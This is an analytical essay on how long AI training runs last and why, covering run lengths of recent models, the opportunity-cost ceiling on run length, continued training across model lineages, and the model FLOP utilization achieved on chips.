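Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) doesn't give the training time of the model it's named after, but it reports 90.0 percent goodput and 51 hours of overhead. If that overhead is the missing 10 percent, the run took 510 hours, or about 21 days. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the small American company Arcee (Bresnu, Veldurthi and colleagues, 2026), trained for 33 days, according to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days of pretraining on chips of a design Nvidia launched in 2020.

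| Model | Chips | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | 21.9 days |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | About 8,000 GB200 | About 21 days (inferred) |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300 | 33 days |
| EngGPT2 | Up to 512 A100 | About 23 days |

None of these runs was at the frontier, so they don't refute the trend. Beam used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. According to FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI companies, it ranked tenth among models with downloadable parameters on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table does show that developers with fewer chips don't make up for it by training longer. Reflection could have used about 12 times as much pretraining compute by running the same cluster for 8.6 months. It stopped after three weeks, which is about the length the trend line gives for frontier models in 2020.

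The only figures for frontier training runs are outside estimates and remarks by executives. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, puts the usual outside estimate for the largest runs at three to four months. The post also infers that OpenAI's models "Spud" and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart, which would rule out a seven-month run between them unless the two runs overlapped. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that pretraining SpaceXAI's largest model, with ten trillion parameters, would take about two months.

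None of this evidence is a measurement, and the three-to-four-month figure may partly repeat what people assumed about earlier models. Still, the evidence is consistent, and the trend has probably not held, at least for pretraining. Runs of three to four months would be about half as long as the trend implies for late 2026, and there is no public evidence of a frontier run of seven months or more.

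However, pretraining time may no longer be the right measure. Beam's 21.9 days of pretraining were followed by 94 hours of midtraining, which among other things teaches the model to handle longer texts, and then by about four weeks of reinforcement learning. The three stages took nearly eight weeks in total, so a database that records only pretraining misses more than half of the training time. If reinforcement learning is also taking up a growing share of training time at other companies, total training time could still be rising even though pretraining is not getting longer.

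### A test of the opportunity-cost model

In spring 2023 a student from the Harvard AI Safety Team, mentored by Epoch AI researchers, tested whether real training runs were consistent with developers weighing a longer run against a later start. The student combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 runs, but only 95 were usable, mostly because the others had no recorded length. For many of the 95, the student recalculated compute from chip speed and run time, assuming 30 percent utilization, and cost from the chips' purchase price.

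The longest run on the list, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or about six months. The versions of the model that the student tested gave limits of 42.6, 9.96, 9.12 and 5.4 months, depending on which trends they included. The run exceeded only the 5.4-month limit, and only slightly. By the formula for runs of the wrong length, a developer whose best length was 5.4 months would lose less than 1 percent of its effective compute by training for six months.

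The model did worse on tests of how developers make decisions. It assumes that a developer buys the best chips available on the day it starts a run. In the data, the average run used a chip design that was 2.54 years old, which meant about half the computing speed per dollar of the best design on sale. Large runs also used old designs, with an average age of 2.53 years in runs of more than 100 hours and three years in runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP.

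If developers traded run length against chip quality, longer runs should have had worse chips than shorter runs in the same year, because they had to start earlier. The student found no such relationship in the data as a whole or in any single year except 2016, which had four runs.

Another of the tests found that longer runs got far more compute per dollar, with run length explaining about 85 percent of the variation among the longer and larger runs. A strong correlation was almost guaranteed, because compute per dollar is by definition speed per dollar times length, and the lengths varied by several orders of magnitude. The student concluded that developers weren't maximizing compute per dollar, since they could have gotten more by training longer, but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It does confirm that most runs were much shorter than the best length, which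 is compatible with an upper limit.

The student also emailed many AI researchers. Many didn't answer, and many who did said they couldn't reveal anything. On EleutherAI's Discord server, members of the group, which builds open language models, said that progress in chips and methods is too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it. They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through, and that an unexpected new method can lengthen a run when researchers switch to it midway. If so, improvements sometimes lengthen runs that, according to the model, they should shorten.

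After about 50 hours of work, the student was more than 95 percent confident that the model doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85 percent confident that it won't in the future. That conclusion seems right for the period studied, but the sample was mostly academic and small industrial runs. Three of the four recent models in the table above used Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Developers that spend tens of millions of dollars on a run may pay more attention to chip quality than the average developer did before 2023.

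### Why the limits mostly survive

In the model, a developer cares only about getting the most compute per dollar by a deadline. Real developers also want their AI systems soon, which can only shorten the run. The model's best run length is therefore an upper limit for real developers, even if they never calculate it and choose run lengths for quite different reasons.

That reasoning defends the limit but makes it hard to test. No run in the dataset lasted longer than six months, and almost any theory that allows runs of up to a year would fit such data, so their consistency with the 9- and 42-month limits is weak evidence for the model behind those limits. The use of old chips also weakens one part of the argument, because a developer that is going to use a three-year-old design anyway doesn't get better hardware by waiting a few months. It still gets better methods, which account for most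 of the nine-month limit.

The student derived a cruder limit directly from the data, of about six months until 2030. Average run length showed no relationship with the year, but the length of each year's longest run tended to increase, and extending that line to 2030 gave 4,758 hours (six and a half months). The model implies a fixed ceiling, so a rising maximum is weak evidence against treating any number as permanent.

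Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote *The longest training run*, later replied with newer data. Training runs for notable models, a broader group than frontier models, had lengthened by about 30 percent a year over the previous decade. He noted that recent large runs, such as Meta's for Llama 3, took up to 90 days. At that growth rate, the longest runs would triple to nine months by the end of the decade, about three years after Emberson and Edelman's central date.

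Sevilla accepted much of the criticism of the model as a description of how developers decide. He wrote that, as he understood it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying release. He still considered the argument coherent and expected a limit of around a year on training runs to be "roughly binding" as long as chips and methods keep improving at recent rates.

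This seems to be the most defensible reading of the theory. It explains why a sensible developer wouldn't plan a two-year run, but not why developers stop at three months instead of eight.

### Diminishing returns and the supply of text

Before a run begins, developers usually decide how much compute the model will get. Microsoft AI derived its compute requirement from scaling laws (fitted curves that relate a model's error to its compute), its token budget, its targets for data quality and the efficiency it had observed in training. The length of the run then depends on how many chips the company has, so a developer with twice the chips finishes the same plan in half the time.

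The scaling law that Microsoft AI fits has the form:

**error = A × C^(−α) + E**

C is training compute and E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The rest shrinks by the same proportion each time compute doubles. With an illustrative exponent α of 0.05, each doubling removes about 3.4 percent of the removable error. After three months on a fixed cluster, the next doubling takes another three months and the one after that takes six. Returns diminish but never reach zero, so the curve alone doesn't determine when a developer should stop. But because each further month adds less, a developer loses less by ending the run when other work needs the chips.

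Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that capabilities kept improving as reinforcement learning compute increased, with "no sign of a plateau", but Reflection stopped after about four weeks. Microsoft AI describes steady gains over thousands of steps, but the gains were log-linear, meaning that each equal gain required multiplying compute by the same factor.

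However, developers that expect many users have a reason to keep training a model well past the point where a larger one would have performed better for the same compute. A small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a larger one of the same quality. For this reason, Microsoft AI trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, although it estimates that the most compute-efficient ratio is around 100 to 200.

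But longer pretraining needs more text. If Reflection had trained Beam for 8.6 months on the same cluster without enlarging the model, it would have needed about 285 trillion tokens instead of 23.8 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including duplicates and junk. If Reflection had instead enlarged the model and the dataset in equal proportion, each would have grown 3.5-fold, and the run would have needed about 82 trillion tokens.

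Developers can stretch the supply of text by repeating it. In experiments with smaller datasets, going through the same text about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much fresh text, but further repetition helped less and less. So data supply doesn't rule out a nine-month run, but it makes one less rewarding for a developer that has already used its best text. Data supply also limits the use of compute from any source, because a cluster 12 times as large would use up the text just as a run 12 times as long would.

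### Other uses for the chips

A longer training run ties up chips that could be used to serve customers or do research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and the infrastructure behind it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or more than $3 billion a month. If a run accounted for a tenth of that spending, extending it by a month would cost over $300 million.

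The lease of xAI's Colossus data center suggests that these alternative uses are worth a lot. xAI trained Grok 4 there, in the largest known training run. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (Krietzberg, 2026) reported that in May 2026, within a year of Grok 4's release, SpaceX, which had bought xAI, leased the entire capacity of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI accounts for the chips' other uses when it estimates the cost of training Grok 4. One of its two methods charges the run only for the share of the chips' useful life that it used, plus electricity, and both methods give a median of $490 million.

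For smaller companies, money or contracts can be the first limit on how long a run lasts. Arcee's 33-day run cost $20 million, nearly half of the capital it had raised, so a three-month run at the same monthly cost would have exceeded its funds. FutureSearch reports that Reflection pays about $150 million a month for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 2, under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Reflection therefore can't be sure of finishing a nine-month run.

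### How fast chips become obsolete

If developers ended training runs because new chips came out, they would abandon old designs quickly. Epoch AI measured how long designs stay in use, from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its time. It excluded consumer graphics cards, as well as any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, which might still be in use. Seven months covers 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design.

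The median was 3.9 years for the five chip designs from Nvidia's V100 (released in 2017) onwards, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for the seven older designs was 2.6 years. Epoch AI gives more weight to the newer group because developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each of those designs, compared with 2.1 on each older one.

Five designs are a small sample. Companies announce models weeks or months after training ends, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Leaving out designs still in use could make them too short if those designs last. Nine frontier models that might affect the result were also trained on unknown hardware. These problems seem unlikely to be large enough to bring the 3.9-year figure down to one year.

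A nine-month run takes up less than a fifth of 3.9 years. Over 3.9 years, the speed per dollar of the best chips on sale roughly triples, at growth of 1.35x a year. Developers evidently keep using chips they would no longer buy. This makes sense, because a chip that is already paid for only has to earn more than its running costs and what its owner could get by leasing it out. Outside the frontier, designs can last even longer. The record for a notable model is a design used for training 6.5 years after its release, and EngGPT2 was trained on A100s nearly six years after the A100's release.

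The arrival of better chips does not have to end a run in progress either. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection resized the group of chips that updated the model, using five configurations in all, without losing any training state. The chips all had the same design, so Reflection showed that a developer can resize the group during a run, but not that it can add a new generation of chips, which is harder.

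Hardware progress is a good reason not to plan a four-year training run. But chips take years to become obsolete, so hardware progress can hardly explain why frontier runs stop after three or four months.

### Rivals' releases

Competition moves fast enough that it could affect how long developers train. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

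In autumn 2026 the pace was faster still. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within 72 hours of each other in September. On September 16, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By November 17, it had tested both models' successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared those two with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and several new Chinese models.

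A developer that had started a nine-month run on the day GPT-6 Astra took first place would finish in June 2027. It would have to guess how capable its rivals' models would be by then, and if it guessed too low, it would have used its compute on a model that was already behind at release. The last month of the run would add less than 1 percent to its effective compute. That gain is too small to justify the risk, because a month is about a third of the longest lead any developer has held since GPT-4.

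Developers also hurry after pretraining. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) reported Musk's May 2026 announcement that a 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok model had finished training and would be released in two to three weeks. The model's reinforcement learning had not yet begun.

However, frequent releases don't prove that pretraining runs are short. A developer can make several releases from one pretrained model by repeating only the later stages of training. Runs can also overlap. A company that starts an eight-month run every two months will have a new model every two months once the first run is done. In April 2026, SpaceXAI was training seven models at once at Colossus 2, according to a post by Musk cited in Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026).

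Overlapping runs don't give each model more compute, though. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of training chips and wants a new pretrained model every two months. It can use all the chips for one two-month run after another, or keep four staggered eight-month runs going, each on a quarter of the chips. Either way, each model gets the equivalent of two months of the whole cluster's compute. But the eight-month runs would start six months earlier relative to their release. If training methods improve 3x a year and can't be updated mid-run, the longer runs would have about 42 percent less effective compute.

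The developer would choose the long runs only for some other reason, such as because so many chips work poorly together on a single model or because it wants to compare models of different sizes. With a fixed number of chips, longer runs give each new pretrained model more compute only if the developer makes such models less often, which would put it at a disadvantage in the competition of autumn 2026.

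## Carrying training over from one model to the next

The nine-month ceiling is based on the assumption that a developer fixes its methods when a run begins. A developer could try to avoid this limit by continuing to train the same model instead of starting each new one from scratch. It might pretrain a model for three months and release it, then train the same parameters for another three months with new data and newer chips, release the result and repeat the process. The third release would have had nine months of training, although no run had lasted more than three. If none of the earlier training were wasted, compute could accumulate for years.

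### What a developer can change in a trained model

Developers save a trained model as a checkpoint, a file that holds the parameters and usually the running averages that the training software uses to size the next update. They can build on it in three ways. They can continue pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict text. They can enlarge the model by adding layers, widening existing ones or adding experts (the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses among), then train the larger model. Or they can do more reinforcement learning, in which the model stays the same size and attempts new tasks.

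| What changes | Continued pretraining | Enlargement | Further RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Any new text | Any new text | New tasks and rewards |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Some parts, with retraining | Layers, width, number of experts | Normally fixed |
| Tokenizer | New tokens, after a temporary loss | Same as for continued pretraining | Normally fixed |

Chips are the easiest thing to change, because any cluster with enough memory can load a checkpoint. The checkpoint can also come from another company. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the coding company Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on Nvidia B300 chips, using mostly code as data.

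Developers can easily supply new data, but a finished model has a harder time learning from it because of the learning rate, which scales every update to the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate as a run goes on, and by the end of Beam's pretraining it was a thousandth of its peak. A developer that continues from there can keep the rate low, so that the model changes little, or raise it and damage what the model has learned. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that raising the rate on a model trained on 300 billion tokens increased its error, even when training continued on the same data, and that the error was slow to come down. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) reports that any increase in the rate lowered test scores when researchers extended a model's training from 8 trillion tokens to 8.3 trillion.

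The damage can still be worth it if there is enough new text. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), every model that continued training with a learning rate that was raised and then lowered did better than one trained from scratch on the new dataset alone. But this comparison leaves out the compute used for the continued models' earlier training.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is harder to change because a model has separate parameters for each token. *KMMLU* (2024), which introduced a Korean-language test, tracked a version of Llama 2 with new tokens added by developers. The model's score fell at first and recovered after about 10 billion tokens of further training. That is little extra training, but replacing the whole vocabulary would lose far more of what the model had learned.

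Reinforcement learning lets a developer change the tasks and rewards at almost any time. During Beam's main RL run, Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times, added harder programming tasks 83 percent of the way through, and updated its rules against cheating as new kinds of cheating appeared. The network itself hardly changed, and Reflection even froze the parameters that determine which experts handle each token.

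### Why old training loses value

Enlarging an existing model matters most for the objection, because a developer with a much bigger cluster will usually want a bigger model. It is unclear whether anyone does this with frontier models. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes growing a 120-billion-parameter model in stages on a single server, calls the practice an "open secret". Mallik, Janowski and colleagues write in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) that it remains largely absent from production.

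Experiments by Mallik and colleagues suggest why. They multiplied a small model's parameters by 0.4, padded the arrays with zeros to reach the larger size and added random noise so that the new parts could learn different things. Doubling the size was the most reliable choice. Beyond some growth factor, the enlarged model learned no faster than one trained from scratch. The gains were largest at budgets of about 20 tokens per parameter or less and shrank with longer training. They trained no model larger than 1.2 billion parameters, but the trend is discouraging for large developers, since Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

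Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the length of the earlier training affects the later training. From more than 450 runs with models of up to about a billion parameters, they fitted:

**error = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E**

D₁ is the number of tokens in the earlier training, D₂ the number in the later training, and E the error that no amount of training removes. A larger D₁ gives the model a better start, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. Liew and Kato found this pattern both when they enlarged a model and when they continued pretraining on code and mathematics. It also held when they started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had fallen.

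When they doubled the size of a half-billion-parameter model, the enlarged model was ahead at first, but a model of the same final size trained from scratch eventually overtook it. The comparison counted only new tokens, so the enlarged model fell behind even though its earlier training was not counted against it. The formula also predicts that starting from a briefly trained base will eventually give better results than starting from a thoroughly trained one. They could not confirm this, because random variation hid the differences at very high token counts.

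Some results are more favorable. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) reports large compute savings from starting with zero or one layer and adding the rest during training, for models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, these savings come from using less compute in the early steps of a new model, not from preserving months of work on an old one. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, used a similar method for a production model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, a small fraction of the trillions that large models train on, and then stacking two copies to make 28 layers. The report also warns that training the smaller model for too long may make the larger one learn less from each token, which agrees with Liew and Kato's formula.

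### OpenAI Five and its retraining

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI kept training one model from June 2018 to April 2019 while changing almost everything around it. OpenAI believed that no one had trained a reinforcement learning agent for so long before.

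The team made more than 20 changes to the live model, which they called surgery. In August 2018 they enlarged it from 44 million to 157 million parameters. They gave it new actions and new information about the game, and they moved it to three new versions of Dota 2. Each time, they tried to preserve the model's skill. When they added units to a layer, they set the units' outgoing connections to zero, so the rest of the network behaved as before until training changed them. After each surgery they held the learning rate at zero for several hours. They phased in new actions over a growing share of the practice games.

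In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, team OG. OpenAI had switched the model to the latest version of the game eight days earlier, which would have been impossible if it had had to restart training. OpenAI then trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final versions of the game, the network and the code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to July 12, 2019 |
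| Calendar time | 296 days, of which 180 were training | 55 days |
| Compute for updating the model | 820 ± 50 PFLOP/s-days (7.1 × 10²² FLOP) | 150 ± 5 PFLOP/s-days (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) |
| Result | Beat OG 2–0, at 770 ± 50 PFLOP/s-days | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

OpenAI Five used 5.5 times as much compute as Rerun and ended up much weaker. Rerun was still improving when Berner and colleagues stopped it, so the gap in strength could have been wider.

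Old methods account for only part of the extra compute. Some of it went to experiments on the live model, and the lessons from those experiments made Rerun possible. But Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five had leveled off below the skill Rerun reached, which suggests that more training would not have closed the gap. Surgery could add parts to the network but seldom remove them, so obsolete inputs stayed in place with constant values. One team member found that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero made the model win about 55 percent of games against its unaltered self, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

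A model's training history can also help it. When Rerun trained with every item in the game from the start, one item, the Divine Rapier, set off a feedback loop that lowered Rerun's skill. OpenAI Five had avoided this, probably because it first encountered the item late in training.

The team roughly estimated that restarting after each of 20 major surgeries, at two months each, would have taken 40 months. In practice, they would probably have restarted less often. OpenAI Five used enough compute for five runs the size of Rerun, one every two months, although the early runs would have used worse methods. Surgery was therefore a good way to adopt frequent small changes and test them on a strong player, but a poor substitute for an occasional fresh start. Language model developers have less need to test ideas this way because they can try changes on small models first, as Reflection did for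 Beam with models of 300 million to 6 billion active parameters.

### Recent models built on earlier ones

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' parameters, has both trained models from scratch and continued training earlier ones. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours. A year after V3, DeepSeek released V3.2, which it built by continuing to train V3.1-Terminus, a descendant of V3.

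The continuation changed the attention mechanism. V3.2 compares each token with 2,048 earlier ones, selected by a small added network called the indexer, instead of with all of them. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek first trained the indexer for 2.1 billion tokens with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained everything together for 943.7 billion, or 6 percent of V3's token count. At the 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this would have taken about 170,000 GPU-hours, though V3.2's longer sequences probably increased that figure.

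DeepSeek appears to have trained its next generation from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the smaller model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Both models began with ordinary attention, which V3.2 had already replaced, and the smaller one began with sequences of only about 4,000 tokens. For most of the smaller model's training, DeepSeek also used a learning rate 37 times as high as in the continued training that produced V3.2. DeepSeek thus continued an old model to make a modest change with little compute, but apparently started from new parameters when it had more than twice as much training to do.

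Reflection carried Beam's reinforcement learning across twelve successive jobs within one release. Over those jobs, the group of chips that updated the model went through five configurations, the largest with 1,920 GPUs. The system saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps, including the model, the running averages and the position in the task data, so a new job could continue where the last one had stopped. Being able to resume this way removes a practical obstacle to long training, but it doesn't make early training more valuable.

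### What counts as a run

A run is best defined as one planned stretch of training on one set of parameters, including any interruptions and restarts. A lineage is all the training that contributed to a model, however many runs it took. By these definitions, Beam's twelve RL jobs were one run, while V3.2 came from a short run at the end of a long lineage.

OpenAI Five is harder to classify. Berner and colleagues call it a single run. It trained for 180 days, or 4,320 hours, so it is almost certainly the longest run in the Harvard student's dataset. It took 9.7 calendar months, longer than the student's 9.12-month limit and the 5.4-month one. But this hardly refutes the ceiling, because the team updated its methods about every two weeks instead of freezing them.

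A model's compute can differ many times over depending on whether we count only the training done for that release or the training of its whole lineage. DeepSeek's V3.2 activates 37 billion parameters per token, as V3 did, so by the 6-FLOP rule its continued pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 94 percent less than V3's pretraining. Adding V3's pretraining brings the lineage to at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 17 times the figure for V3.2 alone and at least 6 percent more than the figure for V3.

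Beam shows why the count should not be limited to training that updated the released parameters. Reflection trained two specialist models, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for safety and conversation. It then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate both. The four-week RL run updated one of the specialists and not the released parameters, but much of Beam's ability comes from that run, so it belongs in the total for the release.

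The measured benefit of reusing a model also depends on whether the old model's training compute is counted. In *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), an enlarged mixture-of-experts model scored 10.6 percent higher on average than one trained from scratch with the same amount of compute as was used to enlarge and further train the old model. When the old model's original training was also counted, enlargement was about as good as starting from scratch or slightly better. The first comparison is more relevant to a developer that already has the old model, because it can't get that compute back, but the second matters more for estimating how much compute developers can accumulate.

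Adding lineage totals across models, however, counts shared training more than once. *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (2025) proposes training a small model, then enlarging it into a medium one and then a large one, using only as much compute in total as the large one would need from scratch. If training the three separately would take 1, 2 and 4 units of compute, training the whole family this way takes 4. Their lineage totals add up to 7, because that sum counts the small model's training three times and the medium model's additional training twice.

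Regulators also have to decide which training runs count toward a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a model enlarged from a smaller trained one learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. A threshold that counted only the latest run would miss the compute used to train the smaller model.

### How far the ceiling moves

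In the formula for the best run length, carrying training over reduces the penalty for starting with old methods. If a developer can adopt a share *s* of later improvements (measured on a logarithmic scale) without starting again, the best length becomes 1/(*p* + (1 − *s*)*a*), where *p* and *a* are the growth rates of price-performance and methods. With the 2025 inputs, adopting half of the improvements gives the 14 months calculated earlier, instead of 8.6 months with none. Adopting a quarter gives 10.7 months, and adopting three-quarters gives 21.

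No one has measured *s* for a frontier model. Better data, new RL tasks and some changes to attention carry over fairly well, but a much larger network or a thorough redesign carries over badly. Developers can therefore probably extend a lineage well past nine months, but not indefinitely. The formula also leaves out an effect Liew and Kato measured, that long earlier training makes later training less productive.

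Even if old training kept all its value, it could add only a limited amount of compute, because clusters grow so quickly. Epoch AI's trends of 1.69x a year for the number of chips and 1.41x for their peak speed imply that a developer's cluster becomes 2.38 times as fast each year. It therefore did 42 percent as much work per day a year ago as it does now, and 18 percent as much two years ago. If the developer had always used the whole cluster to train one model, that model's total compute would equal 13.8 months of the cluster's present output (1/ln 2.38 years). An 8.6-month run on the same growing cluster gets the equivalent of 6.4 months, so the continuously trained model would have only 2.2 times as much compute as that run, and 4.5 times as much as a run of three and a half months.

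If computing capacity grows 4.5x a year, as Epoch AI's estimates imply for OpenAI in 2025, all the developer's past compute equals only eight months of output at the current rate. In both cases the developer gets the gain from carrying training over only once. With growth of 2.38x a year, a lineage reaches 82 percent of its maximum advantage after two years, and from then on its compute grows little faster than the cluster.

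## How much of a chip's theoretical speed training uses

Besides training for longer, a developer can get more compute from the same chips by using more of their theoretical speed. Large runs use between about a sixth and a little over half of it. Physical limits explain some of the shortfall, and better software could recover some of it. Developers also give up speed on purpose, because the model that uses the chips most fully is often not the best one they could train for the same money.

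### What MFU counts

Written out, model FLOP utilization is:

**MFU = (model FLOP per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak speed)**

Training Beam took 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token by the 6-FLOP rule. At Beam's steady MFU of 21 percent, each chip did 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work, enough to process about 3,400 tokens a second.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts all the calculations the chips perform, including the recomputation that MFU leaves out. If the software recomputes the whole forward pass, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that Nvidia trained on 256 GB200 chips. The training software reported an MFU of 26 percent, while counters on the chips showed 34 percent. When the engineers included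 recomputation, the software's figure rose to 33 percent, which is the HFU as defined here.

The difference matters because recomputation slows training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) found that recomputing every block of a test model cut peak memory use by 25 percent and training speed by 21 percent. Most of that slowdown would not show up in HFU. Reflection had enough memory to pretrain Beam without recomputation, but it recomputed all the intermediate results during reinforcement learning on long texts.

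Monitoring tools usually show a third figure, often labelled "GPU utilization", which is the share of time the chip is running any program. It can be near 100 percent while the arithmetic units are idle, for example when the program is waiting for data from another chip. At one Nvidia robotics lab, a debugging option that had been left on made 256 chips check with each other over a slow connection every time they exchanged data. Switching it off raised the use of the arithmetic units 2.5-fold.

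MFU has its own weakness, because it depends on a correct count of the model's FLOP. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-chip job with a reported MFU of 54 percent, apparently one of the best in the company, when the correct figure was 18 percent. The software had overcounted the FLOP because it assumed that the experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed them to 512.

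### Which peak to divide by

The GB200's peak speed is 2,500 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in 16 bits, about 5,000 in 8 bits and 10,000 in 4 bits. A run that does 1,000 TFLOP/s of useful work on each chip could have any of these utilizations:

| Peak in the denominator | TFLOP/s | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 40% |
| Half the operations in 16 bits, half in 8 bits | 3,333 | 30% |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 20% |
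| 4-bit | 10,000 | 10% |

Pedersen and colleagues calculate the peak for a mixture of formats by adding up the time the chip would need at full speed for the work in each format, then dividing the total FLOP by that time. This gives 3,333 TFLOP/s in the second row, less than the simple average of 3,750, because the slower format takes more of the time.

Advertised speeds can also mislead. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that Nvidia specifies 360,000 TFLOP/s in 16 bits for a rack of 72 GB200s, or 5,000 per chip. That figure is for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a set pattern. Ordinary training uses dense arithmetic, which has half the peak speed.

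*Format-Aware Fusion* divides the speed of its 4-bit runs by the chip's 16-bit peak, and Tao and colleagues do the same for 8-bit runs. This is a fair way to compare the speed of different runs, and it gives the right training compute if the calculation also uses the 16-bit peak. But it can't be used to find how much speed remains to be gained, because the limit is 100 percent only when the peak matches the run's format. Measured against the 16-bit peak, a 4-bit run could in principle score 400 percent.

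Smaller number formats usually lower MFU even when they speed up training. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports an MFU of about 54 percent for Llama 3 405B in 16 bits on H100 chips and about 43 percent in 8 bits. The chips' peak speed is twice as high in 8 bits, so the 8-bit run is still about 1.6 times as fast.

The reason is that the smaller format speeds up only part of the work. Suppose matrix multiplications take a share *f* of the time and the new format halves the time they take. The whole step then becomes faster by a factor of:

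**1 / (1 − f/2)**

Matrix multiplications take about 70 percent of the time for Llama 3 405B and less than half for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's training software. The formula gives a speedup of 1.54x for Llama, close to the 1.6x that Patel and Nishball's figures imply, and at most 1.33x for DeepSeek-V3. In the Megatron Core tests on GB200 chips, DeepSeek-V3 trained only 1.22 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so its MFU fell from 34 to 21 percent.

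In one large run, the smaller formats gave little or no speedup. Pedersen and colleagues monitored a model being trained on 6,144 GB200s with a mix of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. When engineers switched to 16-bit arithmetic alone to track down problems, the chips did about as many FLOP per second as before. Higher peak speed and higher MFU are therefore not independent sources of compute, because when a new chip's higher peak comes from a smaller format, lower MFU cancels part of the gain.

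### Losses on a single chip

A chip multiplies large matrices in tiles, blocks of fixed size such as 128 by 256 numbers. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the last ones with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. A matrix with 4,100 rows needs 17 tiles of 256 rows, enough for 4,352 rows, so about 6 percent of the work is multiplying zeros.

Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead on H100 and GB200 chips. For matrices at least 4,096 wide, it averaged 2 to 3 percent when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5 percent when they weren't. Below a width of 512, it could exceed 50 percent. Developers can avoid most of this overhead by choosing suitable model dimensions, but splitting a model among more chips makes the matrices smaller. GPT-3, for example, has layers 12,288 numbers wide. Patel and Nishball found that splitting each layer among four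 chips, into pieces 3,072 wide, was better than splitting it among eight, into pieces 1,536 wide.

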